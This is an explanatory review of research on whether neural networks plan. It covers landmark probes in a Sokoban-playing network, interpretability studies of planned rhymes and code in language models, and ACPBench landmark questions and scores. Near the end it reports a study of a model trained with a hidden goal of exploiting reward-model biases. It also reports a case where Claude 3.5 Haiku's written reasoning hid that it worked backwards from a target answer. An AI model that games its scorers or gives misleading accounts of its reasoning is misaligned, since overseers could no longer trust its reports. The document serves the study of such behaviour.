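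The procedure that Taufeeque and colleagues found also has no step for finding landmarks. A landmark finder that works backward from the goal keeps only what is common to every way of achieving a fact. The network's kernels extend particular paths, and no known part of the network compares those paths to find the squares they share. Where there is only one way in, both methods lead to the same square, so someone using a probe could easily mistake one for the other.

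### Searching for landmarks inside networks

No published study appears to have probed a network for planning landmarks, but several have probed for related things. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) decoded the positions of walls. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found features for the connections between squares and changed the networks' behaviour by editing those features. An observer could calculate landmarks from a map of the maze, but a network that stores the map has not necessarily calculated them.

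In a small grid world, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a network that had learned to predict an agent's behaviour, and decoded the agent's current subgoal from it. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The subgoals came from the task design, and the paper did not test whether each was unavoidable. For language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded upcoming actions, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for upcoming sub-goals. *ASNets* (2019) supplied landmarks to a planning network as part of its input, rather than decoding them from the network.

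Bush and colleagues came closest to intervening on a landmark. They built 200 more levels with dead-end corridors, and the network solved none of them without thinking steps. The researchers then added the pattern for "the agent will step here" to the entrance square. This was highly successful in layer 2, letting the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. But the pattern represents a planned step, and the researchers used the same kind of pattern to send agents down long, unnecessary paths. The result shows that adding a necessary step to the plan helps, but not whether the network represents that step as necessary.

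### An experiment with landmark labels

The labels would have to be reliable. Fast landmark finders such as LAMA's miss many of the landmarks in Sokoban. Kim and Sridharan note that planners often accept these limits, but a researcher who used labels from these methods would count many real landmarks as non-landmarks.

On a small board, it is practical to test exactly whether a box has to pass through the exit. A program can search every position for a solution that avoids the exit. Four identical boxes and an agent can occupy 64 squares in about 38 million ways, and a level with 35 open squares has only about 1.6 million positions. The researcher would repeat the test after each move, since landmarks depend on the current position, and leave out trivial landmarks and positions that have become unsolvable.

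A probe trained on these labels could still score well by reading the plan. When the agent's plan works, every landmark that lies ahead is on it, and most other squares are not. The example room has 25 open squares, counting the exit but not the square under the box. A probe that called every square on the planned route a landmark would be right about 22 of them, or 88%, without any information about landmarks. A fair test compares only squares that are on the same route and have the same decoded direction. On the five squares in the table, calling every route square a landmark would be right twice.

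Agents also tend to visit landmark squares often. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) reports that many studies define bottlenecks by how often agents visit them. A probe might therefore detect the kinds of squares the agent often used in training, such as gaps between two walls. Since every Sokoban level is different, researchers would have to match squares by their surroundings and by how often the agent had passed through similar places. They should also match the number of moves before the agent arrives, because the network uses partly different channels for near and distant steps.

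A stricter test would use pairs of levels that differ by one change. In one pair, an extra wall inside the room makes the agent choose another route, but the exit remains the only way out, so the probe should still detect a landmark there. In another pair, the change is a second exit in the bottom wall, which leads to the target by a longer route. The agent keeps to its old route and nothing changes near the old exit, but that exit is no longer a landmark because the agent could leave by the new one. If the probe still classifies the old exit as a landmark, it is detecting the planned route or the look of a doorway.

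Finally, the researcher would intervene by adding the landmark pattern, after removing any overlap with the patterns for planned moves, to a square on an equally short route that the agent was not going to use. If the network builds its plans around landmarks, the decoded route should shift to pass through that square. The researcher would need to test many random patterns for comparison, because their effects varied so much in the experiments of Bush and colleagues.

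### From landmarks to planning

Even if the landmark probe passed all these tests and the intervention worked, the network might not plan. A network can learn that certain places matter without working out what follows from a move. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide long tasks into parts, describes algorithms that find bottlenecks such as doorways and keys in records of earlier experience. One simple criterion is that a state appears often in successful attempts but not in unsuccessful ones. Training by reward could give a network the same association. A network that always played in one building might store the exit as a place to go without doing any search, and erasing that information would still disrupt its play.

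A system can also plan without representing landmarks. A program that tries sequences of moves until one works is planning, but it doesn't need to represent the fact that every solution passes through the same square. Planners solved problems before researchers gave them landmarks, and the DRC may well be a planner of this kind. Failing to find landmarks in the DRC with a probe would therefore be little evidence against planning.

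The case that the DRC plans rests on other results. It needs more computation when a relevant consequence is further away. Its weights encode how a move changes a box's position. It drops routes that run into obstacles, and changing the dropped or chosen routes in its memory changes what happens next. This meets the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use, although the DRC evaluates routes crudely, by checking only that they connect and that nothing blocks them. Someone who required a planner to compare the value of complete plans could reasonably say that the DRC isn't one.

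Landmark probes could add to this evidence if they showed how the information arises. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Stored habit | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the corridor behind a landmark | the signal appears equally early | the signal appears after more ticks |
| Use an unfamiliar layout with few doorway-like squares | the signal is weak or in the wrong place | the signal is in the right place, given enough ticks |
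| Close all but one of several exits during play | the signal stays as it was | the signal at the last exit grows over several ticks |
| Add the landmark pattern to a new square | the agent heads for the square | earlier steps also change, for example by clearing a box out of the way |

No single row would be decisive. Information takes time to cross the board in this network, so even a fixed rule about distant walls might take longer to respond when the corridor is longer. The network could also clear boxes away from doorways out of habit. The strongest evidence would be a signal that appeared late, in the right place, on a layout unlike those in training, and then changed the steps leading up to it.

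These tests are practical in the DRC because positions in its memory correspond to squares on the board, so a researcher knows where to look for information about the exit. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but both games take place on a grid. In a network that works with text, a researcher would first have to find where the network represents a future step.

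## Planned rhymes inside a language model

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to find out which it does, and they expected to find improvisation.

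### Tracing the word "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things. So Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. For a given prompt, the researchers could calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. The transcoder only approximates the model, so they treated the resulting map of contributions as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the model itself.

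Tracing back from "rabbit" led to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" fed into features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", which were active on the newline before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" through features for comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" from another poem made the model end the line with "green". The same changes had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include near-synonyms.

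Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. The experiment is good evidence that this model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so.

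### The rhyme and the word

In landmark terms, each token is an action and the goal is a second line that rhymes with "grab it". "The line ends in 'rabbit'" is not a landmark, because a line ending in "habit" would also reach the goal. "The line ends in 'rabbit', 'habit' or some other rhyme" is a disjunctive landmark, but a trivial one, because it only restates the goal. A model has to satisfy it whether it plans or improvises.

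The prompt already contains the information needed to work out this disjunction. The last word of the first line determines which words rhyme, so a record of how that word sounds is enough. The word "rabbit" does not appear in the prompt and the task doesn't require it, so finding "rabbit" active before the second line begins is much better evidence of planning than finding the sound.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for both the rhyme sound and particular rhyming words, but the evidence is strongest for the words. "Rabbit" and "habit" are the model's own shortlist rather than a disjunctive landmark, since other rhymes would also be acceptable. Injecting a word's feature can also shape a line when the word doesn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model with the "green" feature injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Any check that the line had to rhyme was too weak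 to override the feature.

### Working backwards from a planned word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

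The simplest test uses the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might finish with "an accountant". If the model puts an indefinite article before "accountant", the article has to be "an". So "an" is a landmark for that ending and, unlike the rhyme, is a separate step before it. It is not a landmark for answering correctly, because "a bookkeeper" would also be right.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All were good at producing "a", the more common article, but only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. The effect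 was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to act partly through separate features for the article. Working back from a planned word to the article before it resembles the backchaining that planners use to find landmarks.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in a second task, in which some animals leave and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number that remain. This counts against the explanation that the model has stored "an accountant" as a unit, because a model is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog left" that way. Small models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing "there are 1 dog".

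The same models did much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers suppressed that sound and boosted another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in the middle of the line did not help set up the new rhyme. With the new sound still boosted, the models were just as likely to complete it after the original middle as after the new one.

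The Qwen-3 features represent a vowel or a final consonant, so they correspond to the whole family of rhyming words. Features for one particular upcoming word were rare and usually belonged to short phrases such as "in the night".

### Is planning universal?

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same two conditions but conclude that planning is universal in language models from about one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from each family and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Because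 the difference is averaged over many words, it shifts the model from one rhyme family to another without selecting a particular word.

The researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word again without steering. With the first line gone, only the rest of the second line could favour a rhyme. For lines written without steering, all 23 models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. For lines written with steering, the models chose the target family about as often as they had chosen the original family for unsteered lines.

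This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to boost the new rhyme, which may have hidden any help the middle of the line gave in producing it. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by preparing only the last few words, since "in the" already makes "night" likely. Both results would fit if models often prepare a short phrase but seldom compose a whole line around its ending.

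Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The effect at the last word does not establish planning, because that word is part of the prompt and changing its activations may only change which word the second line has to rhyme with. A poet who misread "sick" as "pain" would likewise write a different second line, with or without a plan.

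### Information that the model does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families to distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses. Probes on the newline could predict the rhyming word, and in the largest models they predicted it clearly better than probes on the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size in all three families.

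They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt that differed only in its rhyme, for example one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's ending when they replaced that token's activations at every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
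| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten models left out of the table exceeded 7% at the newline, so a probe can find the rhyme there even in models that make almost no use of it. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing a single layer at the last word stopped working around layer 30, and replacing one at the newline began to work at about the same layer. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole newline at the best single layer. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

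Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may hold only the rhyme sound. The five heads carry information from the last word, and the test counts any word with the new rhyme as a success. A model could pass this test by storing the sound at the newline and choosing the word only at the end of the line. To show that the model had already chosen a word at the newline, the researchers would have to change one planned word to another with the same rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed "rabbit" and got "habit".

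Small models appear not to use the newline to plan the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the injection experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline had a strong but very brief effect. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme about six words later did not shift towards it. The 8,640 lines sampled across all the set-ups showed no sign that the newline controlled the rhyme.

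Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, and so might have missed a plan stored in some other form. A further test avoided features by replacing Gemma 2 2B's entire state at the newline with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The last word of the preceding line stayed in place, so the model could still have read the rhyme from there. Jacopin describes this finding as a limit on how far the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku generalises, not as a refutation of it.

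### Does predicting a later word show a plan?

Some researchers treat early information about later tokens as planning in itself. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures the strength of planning as the share of variation in future tokens that a model's activations can account for. When Llama and Qwen models generated random samples, this share fell sharply for more distant tokens. It rose as the context grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

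Hanna and Ameisen reject this kind of criterion. A model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need a plan. The Llama and Qwen scores could likewise have risen just because the sequence became more regular.

They also tested the objection on a task from earlier research, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on Llama-3 8B's activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. But when the researchers replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models produced the other animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences, such as one about "a small, curious fox", would have suited many animals.

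Hanna and Ameisen are right that prediction alone is too weak a test, but their second condition, the backward one, may be too strict because some plans need no preparation. Someone who has decided to mention a fox can write "a small, curious" first and still have a plan. That plan would meet the forward condition but not the backward one. The replacement test is stronger evidence against the claim that the models had planned the animal, because it bears on the forward condition.

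### Planning and improvising in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in programming as well as in verse. They say a model plans for a later token if some feature already promotes that token, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between the two, and removes the later token from the output.

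Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the criterion. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised a couplet much like the one that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Of 60 short programming problems that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They gave the other 36 neither label, typically because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the features produced gibberish. A version of the model without instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests) solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many of these cases, sometimes towards a wrong answer.

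One problem asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Features for the later "2" were already active just before the model opened the first bracket of this formula. Suppressing them made the model write a recursive program instead, which failed the tests. The "2" is necessary for the formula but not for the problem, since a correct program could add up the terms in a loop. Like "rabbit", it is part of the route the model had chosen, not a landmark of the task.

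### From one line to a long task

Goals such as acquiring resources would be harder to search for than planned rhymes. A pronouncing dictionary shows which words rhyme, and a program can check whether a line ends in one of them. There is no such list of what counts as acquiring resources. Requesting a larger budget, saving a password and keeping a machine running might all count, depending on who decides.

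Features for planned words are also ordinary word features. The "green" feature responds to "green" in many kinds of text, and a "money" feature would presumably be active whenever a prompt mentions a budget. Finding the "rabbit" feature active early was informative because the word was not in the prompt. In an office task with a budget shortfall, the prompt already mentions money, so the method of Nainani and colleagues would often be inconclusive.

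Length is another obstacle. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the newline. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. An agent's task can run to thousands of tokens, many of them tool outputs that the model could not have foreseen. It may also contain no single word like "rabbit" to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader action, such as refusing a request, but a researcher would first have to find a pattern of activations that corresponds to that action.

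Lindsey and colleagues came closer to this in a model that had already been trained to have a hidden goal of satisfying known biases in the systems that score AI answers. One bias favoured adding a short rhyme about the task after a poem. Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user, and suppressing them reduced the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew which goal to look for. The model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, a bias that its training had targeted directly, unlike the rhyme. Most of the support for that answer came from pathways that did not involve the goal features, so training had apparently made the recommendation partly a habit. The behaviour alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the goal mattered.

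Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act. A model that has written "I will need more credits" can reread the sentence later, so its activations don't have to carry the plan through the whole task. Researchers could read such a plan directly, and could delete or edit the sentence to see whether the model's later actions change, much as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit". However, the written steps may not be how the model reached its answer. In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. Researchers who read only the written reasoning would have missed the target's role.

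Current systems may also plan more than these experiments suggest, because the models tested are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and planning generally increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training on a model's own outputs, as in some reinforcement learning, creates more pressure to plan than training on human text. Human text always supplies the correct next word, even if the model failed to prepare for it.

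As with the office tasks, finding a plan to acquire resources in one task would be weak evidence of instrumental convergence. A researcher would have to show that the same internal features lead the model to acquire resources across tasks with different final goals, but not in matched versions where the resources are useless.

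## Asking language models to name landmarks

Researchers can ask a language model directly which steps a goal requires instead of searching its activations for them. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests models with seven kinds of question about planning problems, one of which concerns landmarks. The problems come from 13 domains, including Blocksworld and parcel delivery, and the researchers wrote templates to translate them into English.

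In one problem, a ferry serves five locations and carries one car at a time. The ferry starts empty at location 0, where car 1 is waiting. Cars 0 and 2 are at location 4, and all three cars have to get to location 3. For a yes/no question, the model reads a problem like this and judges whether a given fact "must hold at some point along any plan". For a multiple-choice question, it picks such a fact from four options. "Car 0 is on board the ferry" would be a correct answer here, because a car has no other way to move. "The ferry is at location 1" would be wrong, because the ferry can sail directly between any two locations.

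Kokel and colleagues used a method from the LAMA planner to identify landmarks, and labeled a fact as not a landmark if it was missing from at least one plan in a large collection.

### Producing an answer instead of choosing one

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removes the answer options. The model has to name a landmark itself, or answer "None" if the problem has only trivial ones. Trivial landmarks score zero, so a model can't succeed by repeating part of the goal. The table shows how some models from 2024 did on landmark questions in each format.

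| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 68% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 65% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 79% | 29% |
| o1-mini | 92% | 83% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 96% | 56% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The last column probably understates what the reasoning models could do even then, because Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens. In the earlier benchmark, which set no limit for o1-preview, that model generated about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question.

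An open question can have many correct answers, so the benchmark needs an automatic check. Stored lists of known landmarks and non-landmarks settle some answers immediately. For any other proposed landmark *p*, a program uses a variant of the exact removal test. It keeps the actions that make *p* true but adds a new fact, "*p* has never been achieved", which is true at the start and required by the goal. Each of those actions deletes this fact. If a planner proves that the modified problem has no plan, *p* is a landmark. Checking a single answer this way can require solving a hard planning problem.

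### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used ACPBench Hard to investigate whether planning is one ability or several. The benchmark has eight subtasks of 130 questions each. They tested open models from three families: Qwen (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), Gemma (2 to 12 billion) and Granite (2 and 8 billion). Each model answered in up to three conditions:

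- directly, with no reasoning first;
- after step-by-step reasoning;
- with a scratchpad, a set of files in which the model could record the states it had checked, the dead ends and its candidate answers.

They analysed the answers with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, each test-taker *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Here, each test-taker is one model in one condition.

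With two abilities, a question has a difficulty on each. In the version that Huang and colleagues prefer, the probability of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ₁ − *b*ⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − *b*ⱼ₂)

A test-taker therefore needs both abilities. Suppose a model is 3 units above a question's difficulty on the first ability and 2 units below it on the second. The two factors are 0.95 and 0.12, and multiplying them gives about an 11% chance of a correct answer. In the alternative version, which adds the abilities, the model's strength on the first would partly offset its weakness on the second, and the chance would be σ(3 − 2), or 73%.

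The product version with two abilities did best on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, but the improvement was modest. It predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both the single-ability version and the version that adds two abilities together. This comparison used only 27 test-takers (nine models in three conditions), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's own division into subtasks may have contributed to the result.

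They call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers what a particular action requires and changes. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what can or must happen across the whole space of possible states. The table shows each subtask's difficulty on the second ability, relative to the average.

| Subtask | Difficulty on structural enumeration |
|---|---|
| Name an action that can never become possible | +3.63 |
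| List every action that is possible now | +1.06 |
| Name a landmark | +0.64 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | +0.50 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | −0.18 |
| List what an action changes | −0.85 |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | −1.64 |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | −3.17 |

Huang and colleagues group naming a landmark with structural enumeration because it was harder than average on that ability and easier than average on operational reasoning (−0.71). The two abilities don't separate the subtasks cleanly, though. Listing the actions that are possible now requires no search through future states, yet it is harder than naming a landmark on structural enumeration and is also the hardest subtask on operational reasoning. Structural enumeration may partly measure the difficulty of finding an answer without any options to choose from.

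Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size, and also improved with step-by-step reasoning and the scratchpad. Structural enumeration hardly changed with model size. It was slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning and worse still with the scratchpad.

### Landmark scores by model and condition

Landmark scores can rise with model size even if the second ability does not, because a small model may also lack the first ability. The average landmark score was 24.5% overall. With step-by-step reasoning, the average was 29.3%, but Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in its series, reached 53.8%. Gemma-4-12B reached 57.7%, slightly more than o1-preview's 56% two years earlier, though Gemma was allowed to reason at much greater length.

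The scratchpad helped less than step-by-step reasoning. On 800 questions from all eight subtasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when answering directly, 53.6% with the scratchpad and 62.0% with step-by-step reasoning. In one scratchpad run on a delivery problem, a model had to name an impossible action but chose a flight that was possible immediately, because it had wrongly ruled out one of the airports. It had written a note to check whether other locations could be airports, but never checked.

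Huang and colleagues also tried giving the two models different kinds of help. The table shows the effect on landmark questions.

| Way of answering | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| The same, given a list of the facts that can become true | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| Writing a program that searches the problem | 22.3% | 13.1% |
| Analysing failures and trying again | 65.4% | 66.2% |

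The programs failed mainly because the models described the problem wrongly in code or searched it incorrectly. Huang and colleagues conclude from the whole experiment that models can read a list of the possibilities but can't produce one. That conclusion fits the results for questions about facts that can never become true, where the list raised Qwen's score from 56.9% to 70.0%, but not the results for landmark questions, where the list made almost no difference.

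The difference arises because facts that can never become true are missing from the list of what can happen, so the list nearly provides the answer. But the list includes both landmarks and optional facts, so it doesn't show which are which. Landmark scores rose only when the models analysed their failures and tried again, which also helped with the operational subtasks. This casts some doubt on grouping landmark detection with structural enumeration.

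Some correct answers may also have scored zero. Huang and colleagues checked the benchmark's stored lists and found a fact listed as a non-landmark that they could prove was a landmark.

These results don't establish whether the landmark task is now close to solved. Huang and colleagues did not test the latest proprietary models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger than a 27-billion-parameter open model. An agent that can write working code could also pass the problem to an ordinary planner and run the exact check itself. A perfect score achieved this way would show that the system can find landmarks, but not that the network represents them without the tool.

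### What a correct answer shows

A model that can reliably name landmarks in unfamiliar problems has usable knowledge of what a goal requires. A single correct answer is weaker evidence, because ACPBench Hard accepts any non-trivial landmark, even an obvious one. In delivery problems, Granite 34B recognised that a parcel must be in a truck in the destination city before it can arrive, which takes only one step of reasoning back from the goal. In the robot task, "in the lab" is similarly close to the goal and "holding the key" is several steps further back, but both would score the same.

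A model may also name a fact because facts of that kind are usually landmarks, without working out whether this one is. In problems about a grid with locked squares, most of GPT-4o's correct answers were about holding a key. Adding a second key that opens the same lock would test whether the model had worked out its answer, because holding the first key would no longer be necessary.

Huang and colleagues trained probes on the Qwen models' activations to tell valid answers from invalid ones. The probes were right 88% of the time for the effects of an action but only about 58% for landmarks, which suggests that the models' knowledge of landmarks is limited. Unlike the studies of Sokoban and mazes, this study tried to read landmark status directly from a network. However, the probes classified candidate answers to a question, and a model carrying out a task might represent its landmarks differently.

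A model that can name a landmark might not use it when it acts. In their work on the first benchmark, Kokel and colleagues trained a Granite model with 8 billion parameters on questions from eight domains, then tested it on a separate benchmark that required complete plans.

| Domain | Landmark questions, multiple choice | Plan generation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 50% → 100% | 24 → 44 |
| Logistics | 10% → 80% | 14 → 15 |

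In Logistics, the model became much better at recognising landmarks but hardly better at producing plans. The evidence is thin, since each landmark score is based on ten questions and the training covered all seven subtasks. It is also unclear from the paper whether the plan scores are percentages or numbers of problems solved. Still, the result gives a reason not to treat answers about landmarks as a measure of planning.

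The opposite gap also seems to exist, since a model can often take a useful step without being able to identify what every plan has in common. All 11 large models in ACPBench Hard were better at choosing an action that brought the goal closer than at naming a landmark. GPT-4o scored 55% on choosing an action and 29% on naming a landmark, while o1-preview scored 80% and 56%. Choosing an action may simply be easier, because most problems offer fewer than ten possible actions and several may be right.

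### Comparing answers with actions

To connect the two abilities, researchers could give a model the same problems in two forms. In one, the model answers questions about landmarks. In the other, it carries out the task one action at a time in a simulator, with no mention of landmarks. Each form would need a separate conversation so that the model's answers could not influence its actions.

Success at the task would not be enough to show that an agent had identified the landmarks, because every successful plan passes through all of them. The problems would have to be ones in which an agent does worse if it overlooks a landmark. Suppose a robot has to analyse a sample in a lab. A one-way chute leads from the hall to a yard, where a locked gate leads to the lab. A key is in a closed drawer in the hall. In version A, this is the only key. In version B, another key lies in the yard.

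| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Is holding the hall key a landmark? | yes | no |
| Shortest plan | open the drawer, take the key, go down the chute, unlock the gate, enter the lab, analyse | go down the chute, take the yard key, unlock the gate, enter the lab, analyse |
| Result of going down the chute first | the robot can never reach the lab | the robot loses nothing |

A model that takes the hall key in A and leaves it in B is responding to whether the key is necessary. If it takes the key in both, it may just have a habit of collecting keys. If it answers the landmark question correctly for both versions but goes straight down the chute in A, it has knowledge that it doesn't use.

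In a third form of the problem, the researchers could tell the model, before it acts, that it will need the hall key. If a model that couldn't name the landmark then succeeds, it had failed only because it lacked that information. If a model that had already named the landmark correctly succeeds only after the reminder, it had the information but did not use it when acting.

Recording activations in both forms would show whether answering and acting draw on the same information. The researchers would train a probe on the question form to distinguish landmarks from other facts, with the same kinds of controls as in Sokoban, then apply it without retraining to the moment before the robot's first action. If the probe detected the hall key as a landmark in A but not in B, the information would be present without being asked for. If changing the activations from "necessary" to "not necessary"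 in A then sent the robot down the chute without the key, the model must have been using that information. The change should not affect other behaviour, such as the robot's ability to open the drawer when told to.

In at least some runs, the models would need to act without writing out their reasoning. Otherwise the probe might only be detecting a written sentence such as "I need the key first". The experiment also needs a model whose activations distinguish landmarks much better than the Qwen models' did.
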